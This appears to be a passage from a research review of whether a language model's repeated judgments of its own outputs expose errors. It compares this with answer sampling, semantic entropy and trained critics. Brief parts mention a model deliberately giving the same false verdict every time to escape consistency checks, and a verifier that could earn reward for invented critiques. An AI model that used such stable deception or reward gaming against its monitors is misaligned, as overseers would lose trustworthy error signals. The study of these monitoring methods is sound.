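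The gap between a model's first score and its score in a fresh context could still help flag broken patches. Khullar and colleagues found that models inflate the scores of their own broken patches more than those of their working ones, so a large drop in a fresh context is a bad sign. But much of that signal may come from the fresh score alone. If the first score is nearly always 9, the gap is 9 minus the fresh score, and the two rank the patches almost identically. For the gap to add information, patches with the same fresh score would have to be broken more often when the first score was higher. That is possible if a model inflates its scores most for the mistakes it finds most convincing. But the scores inside the conversation ranked working patches above broken ones about nine times in ten, so a high first score is more likely to be weak evidence that the patch works.

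A team can test this by comparing patches with the same fresh score and known test results, and checking whether those with a higher first score fail the tests more often. If the team already collects both scores, it can do this on its own past work without calling the model again.

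## Which errors does a stable judgment hide?

Asking a model to judge its work again exposes only the part of an error that changes from run to run. The part that stays the same can come from a false belief, a lenient standard or, in principle, a deliberate choice to give the same false verdict every time.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians call the recurring part of an error bias and the changing part variance. If a patch deserves a score of $t$ and the model gives it $k$ scores with mean $\bar{s}$, the mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

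$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(s_i-t)^2 = (\bar{s}-t)^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(s_i-\bar{s})^2.$$

You can calculate the variance from the scores alone, but for the bias you also need to know the correct score for the patch. In this invented example, patch A is broken and patch B works.

| Patch | Deserved score | Scores given | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
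| A | 4 | 9, 8, 9, 10, 9 | 25 | 0.4 | 25.4 |
| B | 8 | 4, 9, 7, 9, 6 | 1 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The error for patch A is more than five times as large as the error for patch B, but patch B looks much less stable, so a reviewer would see it first. Collecting more scores for patch A would only make the team more confident in the 9.

Pass-or-fail verdicts have the same limit. If a broken patch passes each judgment with probability $p$, it passes all $k$ independent judgments with probability $p^k$. Ten judgments would miss the patch 11% of the time if $p$ is 0.8, but 90% of the time if $p$ is 0.99.

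### How much of the error recurs?

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured bias and variance for several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family. They generally sampled each task at least 30 times and calculated error-incoherence, their term for the share of the error that came from variance. On SWE-bench, they recorded which tests each patch passed and compared the results with those of a patch that passes every test.

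Variance made up a larger share of the error on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Task difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because variance also made up a larger share of the error in longer attempts at the same task, although these were about as successful as the shorter ones.

On easy questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. This share can rise even when variance falls. If squared bias falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, variance goes from a third of the error to half.

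These results are encouraging for repeated checks on long, difficult tasks, where more of the error varies between attempts. But they measure variation across separate attempts at a task, while a self-judgment concerns one finished patch. A model could write a different faulty patch on each attempt and still approve every one.

Hägele and colleagues also averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, but the bias didn't change. They warn that bias could become the larger source of error when training rewards something other than what the developers wanted. For example, a coding model rewarded for patches that merely look thorough might approve such patches every time.

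### Wrong in the same way every time

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted stable errors directly. The researchers asked models factual questions about science and trivia, each once at temperature 0 and then 15 times at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise.

Across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or became slightly more common. One model always named aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal. The right answer is magnesium, but many websites contain the same mistake, so the model may have learned it in training. Such errors can be dangerous. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes a medical question to which Llama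 3 8B Instruct repeatedly answers tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy.

Tan and colleagues then tested four types of error detector on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The first two were token probability and P(True). The third, semantic entropy, measures how much several sampled answers vary in meaning. The fourth was a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activations. The table shows their AUROCs, averaged over four models and two datasets.

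| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Trained probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on self-consistent errors, because the researchers had selected errors that varied little. Some correct answers do vary, so they get higher entropy scores than these errors, and the AUROC falls below 0.5.

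The result for P(True) is more informative because P(True) is a self-judgment. Its AUROC of 0.66 is weak but better than chance, so a model's judgment can show some doubt about an answer that the model gives every time. Asking the model to judge its answer could therefore expose a few errors that asking it to answer again would not. But the experiment measured the level of a single judgment, not whether the judgment changed.

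Stable errors are also common in newer models. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions, mostly from professional exams. They also made three variants of each question for each of up to ten types of change, such as paraphrasing it or reordering the options. The table shows how often the original answer was wrong by level of agreement, from 0 to 1, among the original answer and the answers to its variants.

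| Agreement | Share of all cases | Error rate | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 89.7% | 5.8% | 60% |
| Below 0.8 | 10.3% | 33.7% | 40% |

Reviewing the low-agreement cases would give a useful lift of 3.9 but miss 60% of the errors. In 78% of those missed errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. The two models shared 3.5 times as many high-agreement errors as would be expected if they failed independently. Some of that excess is unsurprising, because a hard question is likely to mislead both.

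### When repetition makes a wrong score more precise

Sunkavalli's study compares bias and variance in models judging student essays rather than their own work. On Brazilian exam essays marked out of 1,000, the most lenient of the 12 models gave an average score 219 points higher than the most severe.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe model, scoring an average of 189 points below the human scores. Even after averaging three runs, its root-mean-square error was 243 points. Bias accounts for about 60% of the mean squared error ($189^2/243^2$). If the model's variation between runs was typical of the group, that variation accounts for only about 1%, and averaging infinitely many runs would reduce the root-mean-square error only from 243 points to 242. Sunkavalli notes that replication makes a biased estimate more precise without removing the bias.

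A bias that lowers every score by the same amount is a problem mainly when there is a pass mark. Sunkavalli could correct much of it by comparing a model's scores with human scores on a sample of essays and subtracting the average difference. With a sample of 100 essays, this reduced the typical error across the models from 191 points to 160.

Judges also had recurring disagreements about particular essays, which a uniform correction can't remove. Their variance was nearly twice the variance between runs. This is the more serious problem when deciding what to review, because a model that persistently overrates a faulty piece of work puts it in the wrong place on the review list. But the human scores also contain errors, so not every difference from them is a model error.

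### Are more consistent models safer?

Despite these results, Mancoridis and Hitzig found a reason not to choose a model for contradicting itself least. They ran 3,951 tests on ten models, covering 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions. They measured generator-evaluator agreement, which is how often a model confirms that its output has the requested property. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then answers the rewritten question.

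They then compared each model's agreement with itself on medical concepts with how often it repeated mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more were more prone to these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on a medical exam benchmark (regression coefficient 1.116, p = 0.036). An increase in agreement from 0.5 to 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, corresponds to about 40% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

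One of the 12 types of test accounts for much of this link. It checks whether a model will give an answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorse it. That resembles a common medical mistake in the data, in which a model gives broadly sensible advice but doesn't say when to seek urgent care. A model that accepts incomplete work could do badly on both the test and the medical answers. Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that they can't fully separate agreement from a general tendency to say yes.

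Despite this result, instability could still flag bad outputs within one model. A pattern across models can differ completely from the pattern within each of them, as in this invented example.

| Model | Outputs that are wrong | Verdict changes, wrong outputs | Verdict changes, right outputs | Verdict changes overall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | 20% | 15% | 2.5% | 5% | 3 |
| Less stable | 10% | 60% | 10% | 15% | 4 |

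The more stable model makes twice as many errors, yet a changed verdict is a good warning in both models.

Mancoridis and Hitzig looked for a link within individual models by comparing concepts. The coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66), with a margin of error wide enough to allow a moderate link in either direction. The study also never tested whether disagreement over a particular output meant that the output was wrong, so even a precise result would have applied only to concepts.

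Real data on repeated answers show the same difference between comparing models and comparing questions. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a graduate course sampled 50 answers to each of many difficult science questions. On average, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 89% of the time and GPT-4.1 mini 82%, but that answer was right on only 48% of questions for GPT-4.1, against 52% for the smaller model. Within each model, answers were more often right on questions with higher agreement, but the correlation was weak (0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.35 for GPT-4.1 mini). High agreement is a poor reason to prefer one model over another, but a model's low agreement on a question can still help to find its errors.

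### Can changing reasons expose a stable mistake?

A judge may give the same verdict every time but justify it differently. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models write performance reviews and career statements from invented employee data. The same models then checked all 320 documents, including their own, against lists of yes-or-no questions. Each judge repeated every check 90 times at temperature 0.

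The judges' verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average. To compare their reasons, Shergadwala extracted the key number, quotation or claim from each justification, grouped equivalent ones and calculated the share in the largest group. That share was 99% when judges checked whether a review contained a specific phrase, but only 19% when they checked whether it stayed within 200 words, because they kept reporting different word counts.

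Shergadwala calls a judge with constant verdicts and invented evidence a "trapped judge", because a review triggered by changed verdicts would never catch its mistakes. But a judge can give different reasons each time and still reach the right verdict. A judge that counts 185 words once and 192 the next time has miscounted at least once, but the document may still be within the limit. On a question about tone, a judge might quote a different phrase each time, and both could be good evidence. The study didn't compare the verdicts with correct answers, so it doesn't show whether unstable reasons indicate errors. Word counts hardly need this signal, because a simple program can count the words exactly.

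*Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this idea. A model wrote five solutions to a problem and then compared pairs of them to produce a ranking. The researchers repeated the ranking five times with different pairs and measured how much the results varied. In their illustration, all five solutions give the same wrong answer, 20, but the model does not judge their arguments consistently, and one solution moves from first place to last between rankings.

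Using a model's rankings of its solutions alongside ordinary disagreement between its answers improved the detection of unreliable answers on several mathematics and knowledge tests. On HotpotQA, which requires looking up and combining facts, adding the rankings made detection worse for the two strongest models. Their preferences between solutions were close to even, so the rankings contained little information. Errors like the one about aluminium may be equally hard to catch this way, since there is little reasoning to compare.

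The experiment also doesn't isolate stable errors. Chaudhury and colleagues counted a question as unreliable if any of the five answers was wrong, so their results mix questions where all five answers made the same mistake with errors that comparing the answers would have caught. A direct test would use only questions with five matching answers and check whether the rankings are less stable when those answers are wrong.

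Stable reasons wouldn't show that a judgment is correct either, because a model can repeatedly give a coherent argument for the wrong conclusion. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of chatbot replies in seven languages. The judges could write explanations that fitted their verdicts even when the verdicts contradicted human preferences, and asking for explanations didn't consistently improve agreement with people.

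### What changes as models improve

Better models make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be harder to find by repetition. Evidence from Tan and colleagues suggests this, although it comes from older models answering short factual questions.

Reasoning also seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested each of two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using the same parameters. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, typically by about 13 percentage points. Reasoning also made errors much rarer, reducing the share of problems on which the models were right less than half the time from 37% to 14%.

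This and the finding by Hägele and colleagues that longer reasoning goes with more variance can both hold, because Althoubi looked only at wrong answers, while Hägele and colleagues measured variation across all answers. A model that alternates between the right answer and a single wrong one has high variance even though its wrong answers always match. Repeating the question would still expose that error. Matching wrong answers escape this signal only when the right answer stops appearing.

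Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, 60 unstable and 40 stable, and a newer version makes the same 40 stable errors but only 10 unstable ones. A detector that caught every unstable error, with no false alarms, would catch 60% of the older model's errors but only 20% of the newer one's. Removing the flagged outputs would cut the error rate from 10% to about 4% for the older model, but only from 5% to about 4% for the newer one. For the newer model, a clean result from the repeated check would therefore add little to what the team already knew.

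## Does it find more than sampling several answers?

For questions with short answers, repeated self-judgments probably don't find more errors than sampling several answers. Sampling answers and measuring how much they differ is the better-tested method, and no published study seems to show that repeated self-judgments do better with the same amount of compute. Repeated self-judgments are easier to apply to long documents and completed actions, where comparing new samples is difficult or irrelevant.

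### From votes to entropy

Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022. A program sends a model the same question several times, at a temperature above zero so that the reasoning varies, and returns the most common final answer. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), self-consistency with 16 samples raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems to 74.4%, from 67.9% with one sample, while using 16 times as many tokens.

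Voting helps only when the right answer is the model's most likely one. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, taking a vote over 64 samples lowers its chance of being right from 30% to almost zero. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that small models often have this problem on hard science questions, and that agreement among the first few samples doesn't show which questions are affected.

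A vote also produces a by-product, the share of samples that agree with the winner. Low agreement can serve as a warning, but only if the program can tell which answers are the same. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2024, deals with this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing. Usually another model checks whether each of two answers implies the other. If a share $p_c$ of the samples falls into group $c$, the entropy is

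$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

Suppose someone asks a model ten times where a company built its first factory.

| Meaning | Wordings | Samples | $-p_c \ln p_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | "Lyon" (4), "In Lyon, France" (2), "It was in Lyon" (1) | 7 | 0.25 |
| Marseille | "Marseille" (2) | 2 | 0.32 |
| Paris | "Paris" (1) | 1 | 0.23 |

The entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same and 2.30 if they all differed. Without grouping the answers by meaning, the five wordings would give 1.47, so harmless rephrasing would look like doubt. Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. If the other three samples had named three different cities, agreement would still be 70%, but the entropy would rise to 0.94.

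This version only counts samples. Another version weights them by their token probabilities, which many providers withhold, but counting alone may work almost as well. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), the AUROCs of the two versions differed by at most 0.013 on five datasets for Falcon-7B-Instruct, an old open-weight model.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) checks whether a model's other samples support a given response. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) uses a variant that generates a reference answer at temperature 0 and several more answers at temperature 1. A judge decides whether each temperature-1 answer names the same person, place or thing as the reference, and the system withholds the answer if fewer than half match. The prompt tells the judge to ignore whether the answers are correct, so the method measures whether the model repeats its answer, not whether it judges that answer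 correct.

These methods are still common baselines, and they are useful but far from perfect. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports AUROCs for semantic entropy of 0.77 to 0.81 on three open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The range fell to 0.71 to 0.79 when the test included more sources of uncertainty. Results also depend heavily on how answers are grouped. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), a different test for whether two answers match raised the average AUROC across 18 combinations of model and dataset from 0.61 to 0.73.

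Some of the errors that detectors catch may be ones that a reviewer could spot by reading a single answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, re-tested 14 methods for detecting or reducing false answers. The detectors flagged replies in which the model openly said it was unsure more often than they flagged confident errors.

### Answering again and approving again

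Rejudging estimates how likely the model is to approve the answer it has already given. This can differ from how likely it is to give the same answer again, which is what resampling estimates.

| | The model usually approves the output | The model often rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **It usually answers the same way** | Settled, whether right or wrong | A habitual mistake that it can recognise |
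| **It rarely answers the same way** | One of many good answers, or a convincing guess | Doubtful by both measures |

The lower left cell is the main problem for sampling. A model asked ten times for a two-page memo will write ten different memos, all of which may be fine. A program could compare individual claims across the memos, but a correct claim that appears in only one of them would look suspicious. Patches are easier to compare, because a program can run them and group those that pass the same tests. This requires tests, though, and a team with good tests has less need of a warning signal.

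Actions are even harder to check by resampling. If an agent has already emailed a document to a client, a new sample shows what the model would do in the same situation, but several actions might have been reasonable. The reviewer needs to know whether this email was appropriate, which a judge can assess directly. Resampling a long task also means rerunning the whole task, in a simulation if its actions have real effects.

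Signals from within a single run may not fill the gap. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested uncertainty measures on 15 combinations of model and agent benchmark and found that they predicted failure poorly until the run was nearly over. Judging the finished work avoids that problem, but an agent that writes an email would have to wait for the judgment before sending it.

Sampling can also improve the judging. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Think Twice Before Trusting* that a model tends to trust its own wrong answers too much when it evaluates only those. Having the model justify several candidate answers before evaluating the original one reduced the problem. A team that has already sampled alternatives could show them to the judge, but the team would then no longer be repeating the same judgment.

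### Disagreement among medical answers

Some of the clearest figures on what sampling can detect come from a preregistered study, *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (2026). Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on five medical datasets. They sampled ten answers to each question with a plain prompt and used the entropy of the answers to predict errors. They also measured how much accuracy improved when they set aside the half of the questions with the least certain answers.

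| Dataset | AUROC | Gain in accuracy on the remaining half |
|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | 0.73 | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ | 0.69 | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA | 0.58 | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 0.56 | 4.3 points |

Setting aside half of the answers is like a review budget of 50%. Because the halves are the same size, the error rate is as far above average in the half for review as it is below average in the other half. On LongHealth, the error rate was therefore about 20 percentage points higher in the half for review. On MIMIC-IV-ED, where models predicted where emergency patients would go next, the gap was under 9 points.

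The signal was weaker where the models repeated their mistakes. On LongHealth, average agreement was 0.94 for right answers and 0.77 for wrong ones, but on MIMIC-IV-ED it was 0.83 and 0.79.

Using the ten samples for a majority vote instead changed accuracy by only 0.15 points. The vote discards the disagreement among the samples, which was more useful than the majority answer. Prompts that made the models verify their work in several passes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on average. But those prompts used verification to try to improve the answer, so they don't show whether repeated verdicts would have been a good warning sign.

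### When an unchanged answer means more

Agreement was a much stronger sign in a recent experiment. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to name the Reddit user who wrote a comment from the text alone. They ran the test five times on each of 1,240 comments. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

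| Answers over five runs | Comments | Right every time | Right in some runs | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 404 | 310 | 0 | 94 |
| Changed at least once | 836 | 0 | 146 | 690 |

When the model gave the same name five times, it was right 77% of the time, compared with about 30% overall. When its answer changed, only about 8% of the individual answers were right. Flagging every comment with a changed answer would catch roughly nine in ten wrong answers, with an AUROC of about 0.85, but it would also flag two-thirds of the comments. The lift would be only 1.3, though the maximum possible was 1.44 because about 70% of all answers were wrong.

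Agreement means so much here partly because there are countless possible usernames. A guessing model will rarely pick the same one five times, but it can easily repeat the same wrong letter on a multiple-choice question. Ding found that on science questions with four options, 48% of the answers that GPT-4.1 gave at least 80% of the time were wrong. Some of that agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions. The correlation between agreement and correctness was higher on competition mathematics than on the science questions, at 0.31 for GPT-4.1 and 0.52 for GPT-4.1 mini. The answers to those mathematics problems can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

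A verdict on a patch can only be pass or fail, so by this reasoning five identical verdicts are weaker evidence than five identical usernames. Asking for a detailed score or a named fault lets the model's answers differ in more ways, but it also produces more harmless variation, as the 1-to-5 ratings did in the rewording experiments.

The five runs may not have been necessary either. Desai and colleagues also asked for a confidence level with each answer. Across a wider set of public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of 25% or more, which it did for a quarter of its answers. Those texts also included stories, papers and peer reviews, so the 87% and the 77% aren't directly comparable. Still, a team should check whether asking once for an answer and a confidence level is nearly as useful as five runs.

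### Agreement without robustness

A model can give the right answer in every sample and still change it when the context changes. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 factual questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In their illustration, the model consistently and correctly names Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but changes its answer when several other agents name Jacob Palis.

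They propose checking related facts as well. If $p_0$ is the share of samples that answer the original question correctly and $p_1, \ldots, p_m$ are the shares for $m$ related questions, the neighbour-consistency score is

$$S = p_0\,(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m)^{1/m}.$$

A model scores 0.6 if it always answers the main question correctly but gets one related question right 90% of the time and another 40% of the time. Among facts on which the sampled answers agreed perfectly, accuracy fell less on those with high scores when other agents supplied misleading answers or facts. Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35% with the lowest.

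All 995 answers in the experiment began correct, so it measured how easily the model changes a correct answer and can't show whether sampling misses errors. The score also can't be used as a detector in its current form. It counts correct answers, so calculating it requires knowing the answers to the original question and about eight related ones. A version for questions with unknown answers would have to measure whether the related answers are consistent with one another.

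### Comparisons at equal cost

A fair comparison would give both methods the same budget and measure how well each flags errors in the same outputs. No published study seems to have done this, but several come close.

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight reasoning models answer questions from 17 tasks and state their confidence with each answer. They compared agreement among the answers, the average confidence of the samples that gave the most common answer, and an equal mix of the two. The table shows the AUROC for each.

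| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining stated confidence with agreement between answers worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. With few samples, the two signals were only weakly correlated, so each added information that the other lacked. Stated confidence is a kind of self-judgment, so this result suggests that judging and sampling work better together than either does alone. But the model gave each confidence level for a newly written solution, so this did not test judging one output repeatedly.

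The same study tried a judging pass, in which a model read the full reasoning and scored its confidence in the answer. The judge that checked the reasoning step by step reached AUROCs of 0.738 in mathematics, 0.764 in other sciences and 0.715 in the humanities. On the same tasks, two samples with both signals averaged 0.842, 0.796 and 0.751. For a team that can make one extra call, a second answer with a stated confidence was therefore the better choice, at least for these models and questions.

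Judging the same output many times may add little because, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out, a judge fooled by an answer once tends to be fooled again. A majority vote over verdicts can even lower the share of approved outputs that are correct. Suppose half of a model's patches work and each verdict approves a working patch 90% of the time. Of the broken patches, 40% look convincing and are approved 70% of the time, while the rest are never approved. After one verdict, 76.3% of the approved patches work, compared with 75.6% after a majority vote over three. The vote raises the approval rate from 90% to 97% for working patches and from 70% to 78% for convincing broken ones, which is a proportionally larger increase.

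Taking the majority vote again discards useful disagreement. In the same example, 66% of the convincing broken patches would get at least one fail in three verdicts, compared with 27% of the working ones. A team that reviewed every patch with at least one fail would catch most of the broken patches that a majority vote approves, but it would also have to read more working ones.

Other comparisons measure whether judging answers helps a system choose the right one, which is a different task from flagging errors in an answer already delivered. In *SETS*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) had models sample several solutions, check each one, correct those they rejected and then take a majority vote. This improved accuracy by up to 10.9% over alternatives such as plain repeated sampling, but part of the gain may come from the corrections rather than the judgments.

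Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared self-consistency with generating fewer solutions and verifying each one repeatedly. They measured cost as

$$C = S(1+\lambda V),$$

where $S$ is the number of solutions, $V$ is the number of verifications per solution, and $\lambda$ is the length of a verification divided by the length of a solution. With Llama 3.1 8B solving mathematics problems and a fine-tuned copy checking them, verification needed eight times as much computation as self-consistency to match its accuracy. It eventually beat self-consistency's best result by 3.8%, but only with 128 times as much.

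The formula also shows why that result may not carry over to long outputs. In the main experiment, a verification could be twice as long as a solution ($\lambda = 2$), so under the formula four verdicts take as much compute as eight new answers. If a model writes a long report and the verdict is a tenth of its length, ten verdicts take about as much compute as writing one new report. The formula leaves out the compute needed to read the report for each verdict, but reading usually takes less than writing.

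Counting the tokens a model reads can still change the comparison. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a system that checks proofs step by step used about as many output tokens as eight ordinary attempts at a problem, but as many total tokens as 19 attempts. Of the answers it certified, 92 out of 105 were right (88%), compared with 29 out of 35 (83%) for self-consistency with eight samples. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, especially since the 105 answers come from three runs on the same problems.

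### How good the self-judge has to be

Whether judging adds anything to sampling depends heavily on the judge, and a model can be a poor judge of its own reasoning. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) kept the candidate solutions, prompt and decision rule the same and changed only the checker. The model that wrote the solutions approved them about ten times as often as an independent checker did, which made self-checking a net loss. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.47 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, slightly worse than chance.

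Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared one self-judgment, P(True), with the probability the model assigned to its answer on multiple-choice questions. This comes close to comparing it with unlimited sampling, because the share of samples that give an answer estimates that answer's probability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.886 for Qwen2.5-7B, against 0.555 for the answer's probability averaged over its tokens. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, P(True) had a smaller advantage, at 0.667 against 0.593, and for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 it did worse than the answer's probability, at 0.494 against 0.614.

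The averaging makes the baseline easier to beat. The unaveraged probability is closer to what sampling would estimate, and it was often the better signal on TruthfulQA. So a single judgment can reveal doubt that sampling would miss, but not reliably, and it seems to help least where the model has learned something false.

### The missing comparison

A direct test could start with 1,000 requests with checkable results, such as coding tasks with hidden tests. The model would write one output for each request, and every method would have to flag errors in that same output. Otherwise, the two methods could be graded on different answers, because self-consistency normally replaces the first answer with the most common one.

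Each method would get the same number of extra calls, for example eight per output. One would generate eight new answers and score the original by the share that don't match it. Another would collect eight verdicts on the original, each in a fresh context, and score it by the share that fail it. A third would use four new answers and four verdicts. The study should also score each output by how much its verdicts disagree, separately from the share that fail it.

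The main results would be the AUROC and the number of errors each method catches at a fixed review budget. With a budget of 10%, reviewers would read the 100 most suspect outputs on each method's list. If they found 60 errors on one list and 70 on the other, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the study would need several thousand outputs or several models. It should also repeat the comparison with the same number of tokens for each method, because eight short verdicts may use far fewer tokens than eight new patches.

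The study should record both how many errors each method catches and which ones. If two methods find the same 60 errors, a team can use whichever is cheaper. If they find mostly different errors, splitting the calls between them would be worthwhile even if one has the higher AUROC.

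## Does it find more than asking for a critique?

Asking a model for two bare verdicts probably finds no more errors than asking it to write down what is wrong, though no published study seems to have run both methods on the same outputs with the same number of calls. A critique usually comes with a verdict, so a team that asks for two critiques also learns whether the verdict changed.

A critique of the patch that scored 9 and then 4 might point out that a function crashes when it receives an empty list. The critic may be the model that wrote the patch, a copy of that model in a fresh context, or a model trained to find faults. Either a person then checks each fault in the critique, or a model uses the critique to revise the patch.

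### Revising without outside help

Early work mostly sent the critique back to the model. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model write an output, list its weaknesses and revise it, up to four times. This raised the scores of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, but by at most 0.2 points on mathematics problems, where ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain on these problems rose above five points, so the main obstacle was finding the errors.

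Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some earlier successes had depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Without those answers, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of revision. They also repeated a Self-Refine task, writing text that includes a long list of given concepts. With a clearer first prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1.

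A bad critique can be worse than no critique. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a model revise its answers using complaints from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions. The share of instructions the answers satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. It rose instead to 87% when the model was simply told to revise, and to 90% when it received an exact list of its failures.

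These results are stronger evidence against automatic revision than against using critique as a warning. A false complaint takes up a human reviewer's time, but it doesn't break a working patch unless someone acts on it.

### Critics trained to find faults

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help people check code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train a GPT-4-class model to write critiques that would rank highly. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's list wrote more complete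 reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critique named a problem, contractors who read it found a serious fault in 24% of cases. In a separate check, second contractors who saw no critique rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. This fourfold difference may not all be lift. CriticGPT may have picked out worse answers, but its critiques may also have helped or persuaded contractors to see faults they would otherwise have missed.

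Its successor can search a whole code base and run the code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that this reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Developers changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so this is close to self-judgment in everyday use. The 46% and 53% figures are only a rough guide to the comments' accuracy, because a developer can ignore a correct comment or act on a needless one.

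Training a critic only to reach the right verdict leaves a loophole, which Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their verifier read mathematical proofs, listed problems and gave a score $s'$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward depended on the distance from an expert's score $s$:

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

A verifier that gave a flawed proof the right score would earn the full reward even if the problems it listed did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to rate whether the listed problems existed and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by this rating. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The true improvement may be smaller, because the verifier was trained to increase the same meta-verifier's ratings.

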